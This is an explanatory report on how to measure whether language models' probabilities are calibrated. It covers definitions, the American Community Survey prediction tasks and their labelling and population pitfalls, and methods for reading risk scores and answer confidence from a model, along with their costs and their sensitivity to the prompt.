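# Measuring the calibration of large language models: risk scores, miscalibration and evaluation packages

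## What it means for a model's probabilities to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain on many days is calibrated if it rains on about 60% of those days. Statisticians have studied calibration for decades. It now matters in practice for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people use them to judge how likely it is that a patient will fall ill, a job applicant will do well, or the model's own answer is right. Researchers test calibration by collecting a model's probabilities for many cases and comparing them with what happened. They have often found that models rank cases or answer questions well but give poorly calibrated probabilities.

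### The condition

In this report, the population is the defined set of people or questions that the comparison covers, such as all US residents who answered a particular survey. The outcome is what observers recorded for each case, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The risk score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model gives to the event for one case. Despite the word "risk", the event need not be harmful, and could be earning over $50,000 a year.

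Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, apply the standard condition to language models. A model is calibrated over a population if, for every score r that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r

where Y is the outcome. Read aloud: of all the cases in the population that received the score r, a fraction r had the event. If the forecaster gave 60% on fifty days last year, it should have rained on about thirty of them, and the same should hold for the days at 10% and the days at 90%.

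Someone making a decision can act on a calibrated score as if it were the true probability. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without it on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) from carrying the umbrella and 0.9 × p from leaving it at home, so carrying it is at least as good whenever p is at least 0.1. This rule is best for someone who knows the true chance of rain each day, and Gopalan and Hu point out that it is also best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast. With a miscalibrated forecast, the umbrella owner would first have to find out how often it rains when the forecast is 10%.

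Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so no single prediction is calibrated or miscalibrated. A dry day after a 60% forecast of rain doesn't show that the forecaster is miscalibrated. Two forecasters can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain and both be calibrated, because each number is an average over a different set of days. The first may have grouped the day with other humid days, and the second with other days in September. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, therefore warns against reading a calibrated score as the probability for one individual. Gopalan and Hu give a practical example, a disease model that is calibrated over all patients but miscalibrated for the few with a certain medical history. Those patients barely affect the overall figure, and a doctor would be wrong to rely on the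 model for them.

A model that is calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives an example with six cases. Three have a score of 2/3, and two of them had the event; the other three have a score of 1/3, and one of them had it. These scores are calibrated. If the event is more common in another population, so that each case with the event appears twice, the event rate rises to 80% (four of five) among cases scored 2/3 and to 50% (two of four) among those scored 1/3. The model hasn't changed, but all its scores are now too low. Hospitals often face this problem. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a review of medical prediction, explains that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate the risk where it is rarer. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it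 names the population and the outcome.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose 30% of a population earns over $50,000, and a model gives everyone a score of 0.30. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the people who received that score earn over $50,000. But a surgeon and a part-time student get the same score, so the scores don't help distinguish high earners from low earners. AUC measures this ability as the probability that a random case with the event scores higher than a random case without it, counting ties as half. The model's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

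Gopalan and Hu compare the constant predictor with the best possible one, which gives each case the true frequency of the event among cases with the same recorded features. Both are perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone does not distinguish a useless model from an ideal one. Even the ideal model gives scores between zero and one when cases with identical features have different outcomes, as when two applicants with identical CVs perform differently in the job. This remaining uncertainty is called outcome uncertainty, and a model can reflect it but cannot remove it without more information.

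Conversely, a model can have high accuracy and a high AUC but produce scores that shouldn't be read as probabilities. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the example of a model that scores every case without the event slightly below 0.5 and every case with it slightly above 0.5. If the scores are 0.49 and 0.51, every case with the event outranks every case without it, so the AUC is 1, and a cutoff of 0.5 classifies every case correctly. But the event occurred in all of the cases scored 0.51 and in none of those scored 0.49, so each score is off by 0.49. The paper calls this model "maximally miscalibrated", which is a slight overstatement, because scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would rank the cases just as well and, where the event is rare, would be even worse calibrated.

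Relabelling the scores can fix only one of these two failures. An analyst who knows the outcomes of some cases can replace 0.51 with 1 and 0.49 with 0 and have an excellent model. Relabelling doesn't help the constant predictor, because it gives everyone the same score.

### Overconfidence and over-prediction

Scores can be wrong in two quite different ways, and ordinary speech uses "overconfident" for both. Imagine three groups of equal size in which the event happens to 20%, 50% and 80% of the members. Four miscalibrated models might score them like this:

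| Observed frequency | Overconfident | Underconfident | Over-predicting | Under-predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

An overconfident model has scores too close to 0 and 1 for the accuracy it achieves, and an underconfident one has scores too close to the middle. An over-predicting model has scores that are too high across the whole range, and an under-predicting one has scores that are too low. The bottom row shows why people confuse overconfidence with over-prediction. Both models give 0.95 where 0.80 would be right, so someone who checked only the high scores could not tell them apart. The low scores distinguish them, because they are too low in the overconfident model and too high in the over-predicting one. The average score also helps, since it is 0.65 for the over-predicting model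 and 0.50, exactly the rate of the event, for the overconfident one. But a check of the average alone would miss the overconfidence.

Medical statisticians routinely distinguish risk scores that are too high or too low overall from scores that are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on predicting complications around surgery, illustrates the second error with a near-100% risk for a group in which 75% have the event and a near-0% risk for a group in which 25% do. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a 2026 experiment in which 300 novices judged whether pictured white blood cells were cancerous, fits a separate number for each error. It reports that the novices' initial judgements were far too extreme and, on the whole, slightly too low. Van Calster and colleagues cite a coronary artery disease model that also made both errors, giving 4,888 patients in Innsbruck risks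 that were generally too high and too extreme.

The remedies differ accordingly. Lowering every score helps an over-predicting model, but it would push the overconfident model's 0.05 even further from 20%.

Some definitions do not follow this division. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration error, defines a model as overconfident at a given score if the outcome it favours, event or no event, is less likely than the score implies. By this definition, the over-predicting model in the table is overconfident at 0.65 and 0.95 but underconfident at 0.35, where it gives "no event" a 65% probability and the event fails to occur 80% of the time. A report that a model is "overconfident" is therefore worth checking at both low and high scores.

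### Where a language model's probabilities come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called a token probability. After "Paris is the capital of", the token "France" should have a high probability.

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text, and its token probabilities approximate how often people write each possible token next.

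Most developers then train the model further to follow instructions and converse, using examples of good responses and often human preferences between responses. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that training on human preferences scores individual responses, so a model scores highest when it puts all its probability on the single best response. In practice, developers limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

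Wagner and Abend illustrate the difficulty with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A base model completing a sentence about the toss will reflect how people write about coins, and models lean towards "heads" even for a fair coin. To predict the toss as accurately as possible, a model should answer "heads" every time, which puts the token probability at 1 although the chance of heads is still 0.6. Because the probability of the word differs from the probability of the event, Wagner and Abend conclude that a model should write out the probability in its answer. Their argument is theoretical, and a particular model's scores may still match outcomes even if their derivation is doubtful, so calibration has to be tested against data.

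### Risk scores and answer confidence

So far the probabilities have been about events in the world, such as whether a person will earn over $50,000. Much of the research on language models instead concerns answer confidence, the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. A constant predictor can meet this definition too. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, gives the same warning about any model that always reports its average accuracy.

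A risk score for a yes-or-no question can be converted into an answer and a confidence in that answer. A risk score of 0.3 for high income, for example, becomes the answer "no" with confidence 0.7. But the conversion loses information, so a model's answer confidence can be calibrated even when its risk scores are not. Suppose a model gives half the population a score of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, and the event occurs for 80% of the first half and 40% of the second. Every risk score is ten percentage points too low. The model answers "yes" for the first half and is right 80% of the time, and it answers "no" for the second half and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence of 0.7 is too low for the first half and too high for the second, but these errors cancel out. Across the whole population 70% of its answers are right, so its answer confidence is perfectly calibrated.

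The questions usually differ as well. Tests of answer confidence mostly use questions with one correct answer, such as a fact or a sum. These have no outcome uncertainty, so a model that knew everything would be right to be certain every time. But even the best possible model should often be unsure about a stranger's income when given only a few facts about the person. Cruz and colleagues built their test on US census data because an accurate model has to be highly confident to be calibrated on ordinary question-answering benchmarks, so those benchmarks don't test whether it can express real uncertainty. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's risk scores are calibrated.

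The wording in the literature can obscure what was measured. Cruz and colleagues describe their error measure as the gap between confidence and accuracy, but their formula compares risk scores with outcomes. It is worth checking which comparison any published result uses.

### Why the measurement matters

An employer who asks a model for the chance that an applicant will perform well, and interviews everyone above 20%, is using the score as a probability. If the model over-predicts, the employer will interview some people whose real chance is below 20%. In a medical example, Van Calster and colleagues compare two conventional statistical models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data from 2 million British patients. The AUCs were practically equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated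 risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and Framingham 206, so choosing the model with the higher AUC would almost double the number of men selected.

According to *CURA* (2026), a paper on clinical risk prediction, the vast majority of studies of language models in medicine optimise and test ranking, with little attention to calibration.

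A model's confidence in its answers matters even when nobody asks for a number. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take a statement without hedges as confident and may overestimate how reliable it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to legal questions, where models have presented invented court decisions in the same assured tone as real ones. That tone gives a lawyer little reason to look the case up.

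A model's calibration alone is not enough to predict how people will respond to it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that researchers must also measure people's behaviour, as the white-blood-cell experiment shows. The novices practised with an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. Some saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, some saw a well-calibrated version, and others saw only its classifications. When they were tested afterwards without the classifier, only those who had seen the over-cautious probabilities had become better calibrated.

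Developers seldom publish calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures, though they present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

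## Choosing the population and the outcome to predict

Anyone testing a model's calibration must first choose a population and an outcome to predict. The main choice is between questions with one correct answer and outcomes that the recorded features don't fully determine, because the two kinds of test measure different abilities.

### Questions with one answer and outcomes that stay uncertain

If 100 people in a dataset have the same age, education and working hours, and 37 of them earn over $50,000, a model given only these features cannot identify the 37. Its most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everyone, which is right 63% of the time, and the calibrated score for the group is 0.37. A model that scores everyone 0.01 makes the same predictions with the same accuracy, but its scores are 36 percentage points too low.

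Accuracy and calibration are harder to separate on a test with an answer key. A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer but gets only 70% right is overconfident by 25 percentage points. If its developers teach it enough facts to get 95% right, it becomes perfectly calibrated, even though it still reports 95% every time and has learned nothing about expressing uncertainty.

A test of risk scores therefore needs tasks with uncertain outcomes. Cruz and colleagues call such tasks "unrealizable". Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues call them "probabilistic" in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025).

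The analyst can control how much uncertainty remains by choosing which features to show. Suppose the 100 people are 50 managers, 31 of whom earn over $50,000, and 50 clerks, 6 of whom do. A model that is also given occupation should score the managers 0.62 and the clerks 0.12. Predicting that every manager earns over $50,000 and no clerk does is then right for 31 managers and 44 clerks, or 75 people. If the analyst hides occupation again, the calibrated score returns to 0.37 for everyone and the best accuracy falls to 63%. A conventional statistical model needs retraining for each new set of features, but a language model can answer from whatever facts the prompt contains. Cruz and colleagues used this to add features two at a time and see how the scores changed.

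### The American Community Survey and its five tasks

The US Census Bureau sends the American Community Survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and federal law requires them to answer. It publishes individual responses, without names, in a file called the Public Use Microdata Sample, which for 2018 covers about 3.2 million people. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues built five yes-or-no prediction tasks from these records and released them in a Python package called folktables. Cruz and colleagues' package, folktexts, turns the same tasks into text for language models. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still takes its benchmark from these tasks.

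| Task | Outcome is 1 if the person | People included | Records, 2018 | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | had a total income over $50,000 | over 16, usually worked at least one hour a week in the past year, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health coverage | has public health insurance | under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
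| Change of address | lived at the same address a year earlier | aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employment | is a civilian in work | aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Travel time | takes over 20 minutes to get to work | over 16, employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The last column gives results for a conventional method that Ding and colleagues trained on the census records. They conjecture that a well-tuned model of this type comes close to the best accuracy the features allow. If so, even the best model would misclassify roughly one person in five using the ten features of the income task, and the 21 features of the address task are of very little use for predicting who moved.

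Some of the filters keep one outcome from being much more common than the other. More than 90% of the general population lived at the same address a year earlier, so Ding and colleagues restricted the task of predicting whether someone had moved to young adults, who move more often. They set the travel threshold at 20 minutes because that was the median journey in the 2018 data. They simply carried over the $50,000 income threshold from UCI Adult, a dataset that was drawn from a 1994 census survey and had appeared in more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness by 2021.

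Ding and colleagues criticise the $50,000 threshold, which in 1994 was at the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States but the 89th percentile among women. A simple model was right for 92.7% of the women in UCI Adult and 85% of people overall, largely because so few women earned more than $50,000. A low base rate can also make calibration look good. If 11% of a group have the event, a model that scores every member 0.05 is off by only six percentage points, even if it uses no information about them. The folktables package lets analysts change the threshold, and a model is less likely to do well by luck when it is tested at several thresholds.

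The labels don't always match the names of the tasks. In the employment task, only civilians who are currently at work count as 1. A soldier counts as 0, and so does a nurse on sick leave who still has her job. In the travel task, the Census Bureau records no journey time for people who work at home, so by the definition they count as 0.

The address task is the easiest to get wrong. In folktables, a label of 1 means the person stayed at the same address, but Cruz and colleagues describe the task as predicting whether someone has moved. If an analyst compared scores for moving with labels for staying, a calibrated constant score of 0.26 would appear about 47 percentage points too low.

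### Which people the result describes

Results on the income task apply only to the people its filters keep, not to all US residents. The filters leave out children, most retired people and anyone who did no paid work in the past year. Of the people who remain, 37% have incomes over $50,000, and the share among all residents would be lower. A model could therefore be calibrated on the task but give scores that are too high for a randomly chosen US resident.

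The employment task shows that even a written definition can be unreliable. Ding and colleagues say it covers people aged 16 to 90, but it has 3,236,107 records, about as many as the whole survey file, including children. Cruz and colleagues trained their conventional models for this task on 2.9 million records, about nine-tenths of the file, which also suggests that the age filter had not been applied. If children are in the data, the task is easier than it looks, because a model can give a seven-year-old a score near 0 from age alone. Counting the records by age would show whether a particular version of the data includes children.

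The Census Bureau gives each record a survey weight, roughly the number of people the record represents, because some kinds of people are more likely than others to end up in the file. Ding and colleagues state that users must take the weights into account if the sample is meant to represent the US population. But three of the five task definitions don't use the weights, and the other two use them only to drop records whose weight is below 1. The error formula of Cruz and colleagues also counts each record once, whatever its weight.

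Suppose a file contains equal numbers of records from two groups. The event happens to 30% of the first group and 50% of the second, and each record in the first group represents three times as many people as each record in the second. The event rate is 40% over the records but (3 × 30% + 50%) / 4 = 35% over the population. A model that scores everyone 0.40 is calibrated over the file but five percentage points too high for the country. The difference in the real survey may be much smaller, but an analyst making a claim about the country has to calculate the weighted figure.

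Sampling for convenience can also change the population. For the accuracy figures in the table, Ding and colleagues used at most 100,000 records from each state, so the largest states are underrepresented.

### Naming the population and the year

A conventional model learns about its population from the records it trains on. A language model is trained on text about many countries and decades, and a list of features such as "age 50, married, works 40 hours a week" doesn't specify which of them applies. Cruz and colleagues therefore begin each prompt by stating that the person answered a survey of US residents in 2018. Otherwise, the test would partly measure which population the model assumed.

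The survey year matters because incomes rise. A model that bases its scores on today's wages would probably seem to over-predict incomes above $50,000 on the 2018 data, even if its scores were correct for the present. Folktexts loads the 2018 survey by default, but the documentation page *folktexts.acs package*, from socialfoundations, lists a setting for other years. An analyst who changes the year should check that the prompt names the same one.

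No prompt wording can make one set of scores calibrated for every population. The income task doesn't include the person's state, so two 40-year-old nurses with the same recorded features produce identical prompts even if one lives in Massachusetts and the other in Mississippi. Suppose 70% of such nurses have incomes over $50,000 in Massachusetts and 50% in Mississippi. A score of 0.60 would be calibrated over an equal mixture of the two groups, but it would be ten percentage points too low in Massachusetts and ten too high in Mississippi. The same scores can be calibrated in both states only if the rates are equal, or if errors for other people with the same score cancel the errors for nurses. Adding the state to the prompt would let the model give the two nurses different scores.

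The sentence that Cruz and colleagues use is only roughly right, because it mentions US residents rather than the narrower group that passes the filters. In the income task, the model can infer some of this filtering from the person's working hours, but not the exclusion of everyone with an income below $100.

### Leaked, mistaken and outdated census outcomes

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test cases and can recall their outcomes. The census records are public, and socialfoundations, the group that publishes folktexts, also offers the tasks as ready-made question-and-answer pairs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. This format is convenient for researchers, but developers could also easily include it in training data.

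Recalling a particular surgeon's record is contamination, but knowing that most surgeons earn over $50,000 is the kind of general knowledge the test is meant to measure. Wholesale recall is easier to detect when the outcome is uncertain. If the features leave about one income in five unpredictable, a language model that is right 95% of the time must be getting information from somewhere else. A perfect exam score isn't a similar sign of recall, because a model can get one by knowing the material. None of the 17 models that Cruz and colleagues tested in 2024 was more accurate than their best conventional model on any of the five tasks. This is reasonable evidence that those models had not memorised the file, but it doesn't apply to models trained since.

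Testing a model on a survey released after its training would rule out recall of the survey's records, but it wouldn't by itself show whether the 2018 results were contaminated. A model could do worse on the newer survey because it had memorised answers from the 2018 one, or because its knowledge of incomes was outdated.

Mistaken outcomes are harder to rule out. People report their own incomes, and the Census Bureau fills in some missing answers with estimates. The Bureau's *An Apparent Contradiction between the Householder Mover Variable and the Person Migration Variables* discusses householders whose answers about where they lived a year ago seem to conflict with their recorded move-in dates. Such a conflict need not be an error, but it shows that even a simple outcome can depend on which question the analyst uses.

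Random errors in the outcomes have a predictable effect on a calibration test. Suppose the event truly happens to a fraction p of a group, and a fraction e of all outcomes get flipped, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. The observed frequency is then

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If 5% of outcomes are flipped at random, a true rate of 10% appears as 14% and a true rate of 90% appears as 86%. The observed frequencies move towards 50%, so correct scores look too extreme and the model looks overconfident. The shift is never larger than the fraction flipped, so flipping 5% of outcomes can't explain a 20-point gap between scores and frequencies, but it could account for most of a 4-point gap.

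Errors that run in one direction are different. If people tend to understate their incomes, for example, a calibrated model will seem to over-predict.

### Other sources of outcomes

MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, is typical of the answer-key benchmarks. It tests answer confidence across many school, university and professional subjects, and a computer can mark it instantly. But its questions and answers have been on the web for years, and a model that remembers them will be accurate and rightly confident on MMLU but may be poorly calibrated on new questions. Errors in the answer key can instead make a model look worse calibrated than it is. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that is certain of the correct answer to every question scores 95% and looks overconfident by five points. Some answers also go out of date, such as those that depend on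 a law or a medical guideline.

Tables other than the census can also provide uncertain outcomes. Ren and colleagues collected 31 datasets on subjects including finance, medicine and transport, and created extra tasks by choosing one column to predict from the others. They split numerical columns at the median, and for categories they asked whether the person or item had the most common value. This produced 316 tasks with little effort. The drawback of a median split is that about half of the cases lie above the median, so a constant score of 0.5 is almost perfectly calibrated.

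The choice of outcome mattered more than the choice of dataset. For GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in AUC, and the rest was between outcomes within the same dataset. Ranking people well by income is therefore weak evidence that the model can rank the same people by, for example, journey time. This result is about ranking rather than calibration, but it is still a good reason to test the outcome someone intends to predict.

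For a hospital, the test data are usually patient records. These come closest to the real use, and because hospitals seldom publish them, they are less likely to have been in a model's training data, though outsiders will also find it hard to repeat the test. The records contain only what staff at that hospital wrote down, so a patient who has a heart attack in another city may count as having had none. A high-risk patient may also avoid the event because a doctor noticed the risk and treated it. Both effects make a calibrated model appear to over-predict. If treatment has improved, a model calibrated to current risks can appear to under-predict when tested on ten-year-old records, because event rates were higher then.

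Calibration is hard to measure for rare events, even when the records are perfect. If a complication affects 1% of patients, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten cases. The plausible range for the true rate is then about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the sample can't distinguish a calibrated model from one whose average score is 50% too high.

Forecasting questions are about events that have not happened yet, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. If researchers collect the model's probabilities before the event, the outcome can't be in its training data. After the question resolves, later models may have been trained on reports of the outcome, and an older model that can search the web may find them.

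These tests are usually small. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70% probability to each of 50 unrelated events, the share that happen could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Real questions are often related, too. Twenty questions about one election may all depend on the same swing in the vote, so they provide far fewer than twenty independent tests. The population is also unusual because it consists of events that question writers found interesting and whose outcome seemed open. A model calibrated on such questions may still do badly on routine events.

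## Getting a probability out of a language model

A census record is a row of codes, but a language model takes text as input. To get a risk score for the record, an analyst needs a prompt that puts the row into words and a rule for reading a probability from the model's response. Both affect the score, so a calibration result applies to the combination of model, prompt and rule.

### From table row to prompt

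One row of the American Community Survey file might contain AGEP = 42, COW = 2 and WKHP = 40. The Census Bureau's codebook explains that this person is 42, works for a non-profit organisation and usually works 40 hours a week. The folktexts package has a template for each column that turns the code into a short sentence. A prompt for the income task then looks roughly like this, with some of the ten features left out:

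```
This person answered a 2018 survey of US residents.
Use the information below to answer the question.

- Age: 42 years old
- Employer: non-profit organisation
- Occupation: human resources manager
- Marital status: married
- Usual working week: 40 hours

Question: What was this person's total income during the past 12 months?
A: Above $50,000
B: Below $50,000
Answer:
```

The first sentence names the population. Cruz and colleagues write the features as a bulleted list because earlier studies of converting tables to text had found that this simple format worked best. They take the question from the census questionnaire but replace its request for a dollar amount with a choice of two ranges. Someone with an income of exactly $50,000 fits neither range, although their outcome in the data is 0.

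### Multiple-choice scoring

The prompt stops just where the answer letter should come, so running it through the model once gives the token probabilities of A and B. The score is the event letter's share of their total:

score = P(event letter) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose A, which stands for the event, has a probability of 0.30 and B has 0.10. The score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

Models often assign more probability to one letter or position whatever the options are, so the analyst swaps the options, making B stand for the event, and runs the prompt again. If B now has a probability of 0.18 and A has 0.22, the second score is 0.18 / 0.40 = 0.45, and averaging it with the first score of 0.75 gives 0.60. Cruz and colleagues average over every order of the options, which takes two runs per person on the census tasks but would take 24 for a question with four options.

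Cruz and colleagues put P(A) in the numerator of their formula, but in their example question A stands for "Below $50,000". Applying the formula to that question as written would give the probability of a low income, so a score of 0.60 would become 0.40.

Averaging can also make a useless response look like an uncertain one. If a model gives A 95% of the letter probability in both orders, the two scores are 0.95 and 0.05, and their average is 0.50. A model that gave the two options equal probability in both orders would get the same average. An analyst who keeps both scores can tell these cases apart.

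Normalising also hides how much probability the model gives the two letters in total. In the worked example, this is only 0.40, so the other 0.60 is on other tokens. Some of these may be harmless, such as "Above", but others may begin a refusal or a chatty reply. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, note that instruction-tuned models often start with "Sure" or "Certainly", and that their first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly. If A had a probability of 0.003 and B had 0.001, the score would still be 0.75, even though the model would almost never reply with either letter. The total letter probability is therefore worth recording for every case, and where it is low, the analyst should check which tokens have the rest.

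Measured accuracy and calibration can also depend on whether the answer token includes the space before the letter. Many models have one token for "A" and another for a space followed by "A". *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Reading the token with the space gave higher accuracy in every model tested and, in most, a lower expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between scores and observed frequencies. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, the ECE differed by about a factor of four.

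### Numeric prompting

The analyst can instead ask for the probability directly, with no answer options to swap. Cruz and colleagues ask how probable it is that the person's yearly income is above $50,000 and end the prompt with "Answer (between 0 and 1):". They then add "0." so that the next token is likely to be a digit. They take the most likely numeric token, append it to the prompt and run the model again to get the next one. If the first is 7 and the second is 5, the score is 0.75.

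Taking the most likely digit discards the rest of the distribution. Suppose the first digit is 2 with probability 0.40, 8 with probability 0.35 and 7 with probability 0.25. The most likely digit is 2, so the score is between 0.20 and 0.29, even though the model gives a 60% probability to a number of at least 0.70. Weighting each digit by its probability would give a score near 0.6.

Cruz and colleagues also found that each model gave only a few distinct scores under numeric prompting, so many people had tied scores. They suggest that these ties explain why the AUC was usually slightly lower than with multiple-choice scoring, where the scores vary continuously.

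More recent models also favour a few round numbers when they state confidence in their own answers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer exam questions, maths questions and questions about common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct.

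Dai and Wang suspect that models write round numbers partly because these are common in training text. Models still wrote round numbers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 73, and with random sampling, where 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the usual scale were multiples of five. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it.

A model that writes only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 can still be calibrated. But an employer who wants to interview everyone whose chance is above 15% would have trouble using it, because the people given 0.2 may include many whose real chance is 10%.

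### Methods for answer confidence

Tests of answer confidence need a probability that a particular answer is correct. For a multiple-choice question, this can be the normalised probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer, a common choice is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't get low scores merely for being long. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a total probability of 0.216, and its geometric mean is the cube root of that, 0.6. This score takes little extra computation once the model is generating the answer. But it measures the probability of only one wording. When asked for the capital of France, a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so either wording can get a low score even when nearly all the probability is on the same answer.

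A method called P(True) avoids this problem. The analyst shows the model the question and an answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True". This requires one more short run of the model.

Other methods use only the text of the reply. The model can output a percentage with its answer or afterwards. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a separate request for a whole number from 0 to 100, takes the number after the last "Confidence:" in the reply and divides it by 100.

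The model can also choose a verbal label, which the analyst then converts to a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and space them evenly from 0 to 1, so "somewhat high" counts as 0.67. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and gives the model the range for each, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely".

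The choice of mapping from confidence labels to probabilities can determine whether a model appears calibrated. Suppose a model always picks the highest label and is right 95% of the time. It is overconfident by five percentage points if the label counts as 1, and perfectly calibrated if it counts as 0.95, the middle of the top range. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) includes a test that can help an analyst choose a mapping. The analyst asks a model for the phrase that best describes a number, asks what number that phrase suggests, and compares the two numbers.

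Sampling gives a confidence score without asking the model for one. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) have a model answer the same question many times with random sampling. A second language model reduces each reply to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same. The most common answer is the prediction, and its share of the samples is the confidence. If 14 of 20 replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.70.

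Small samples overstate this confidence, because the largest group is partly the largest by luck. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, each has a true share of 0.50, but the more common answer in ten samples has an average share of about 0.62. The second model can also group the replies incorrectly.

Sampling yes-or-no answers is a poor way to get a risk score, because a model may give the more likely answer every time. For a person with a 37% chance of the outcome, the share of "yes" answers would then be 0.

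### Cost and access

| Method | What it measures | Runs per case | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice scoring | Risk score or answer confidence | One short run per option order | Token probabilities |
| Numeric prompting | Risk score | Two short runs, or one written reply | Token probabilities for reading digit by digit, otherwise text |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Answer confidence | None beyond the answer | Token probabilities |
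| P(True) | Answer confidence | One short run after the answer | Token probabilities |
| Stated percentage or verbal category | Answer confidence | None or one after the answer | Text |
| Sampling and grouping | Answer confidence | Ten or more full answers, plus the grouping | Text and random sampling |

The computation adds up on a large population. Cruz and colleagues tested income scores on 160,000 people, so scoring both option orders took 320,000 short runs per model. Sampling 20 answers per person would take 3.2 million full replies.

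Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can read every token probability. Many commercial services return only text, and some return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, which may not include both answer letters. When Cruz and colleagues published in 2024, OpenAI's service returned enough probabilities for multiple-choice scoring. Token probabilities are often unavailable for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so comparisons that include these models tend to use stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that people and automated systems usually see only the text too, so stated confidence is closer to what they rely on.

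### How much the prompt matters

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much token probabilities depend on the surrounding text. They asked each of five open instruction-tuned models for short answers to questions from four datasets. Each reply contained a best guess and a stated probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer fixed and calculated the geometric mean of its token probabilities after different prompts.

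The mean score was 0.149 after a prompt with only the question and the word "Answer:", and 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability. The average calibration error of the token scores was almost the same (0.309 and 0.308), but the mean score was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt.

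Changing the prompt could also reverse which method was better calibrated. With the bare question, the calibration errors of the token scores and the stated probabilities differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the original prompt changed this difference by 0.287 and reversed the ranking in 8 of the 20 combinations. The wording of the instruction had the largest effect, changing the difference by 0.175, whereas moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the reply changed it by only 0.031.

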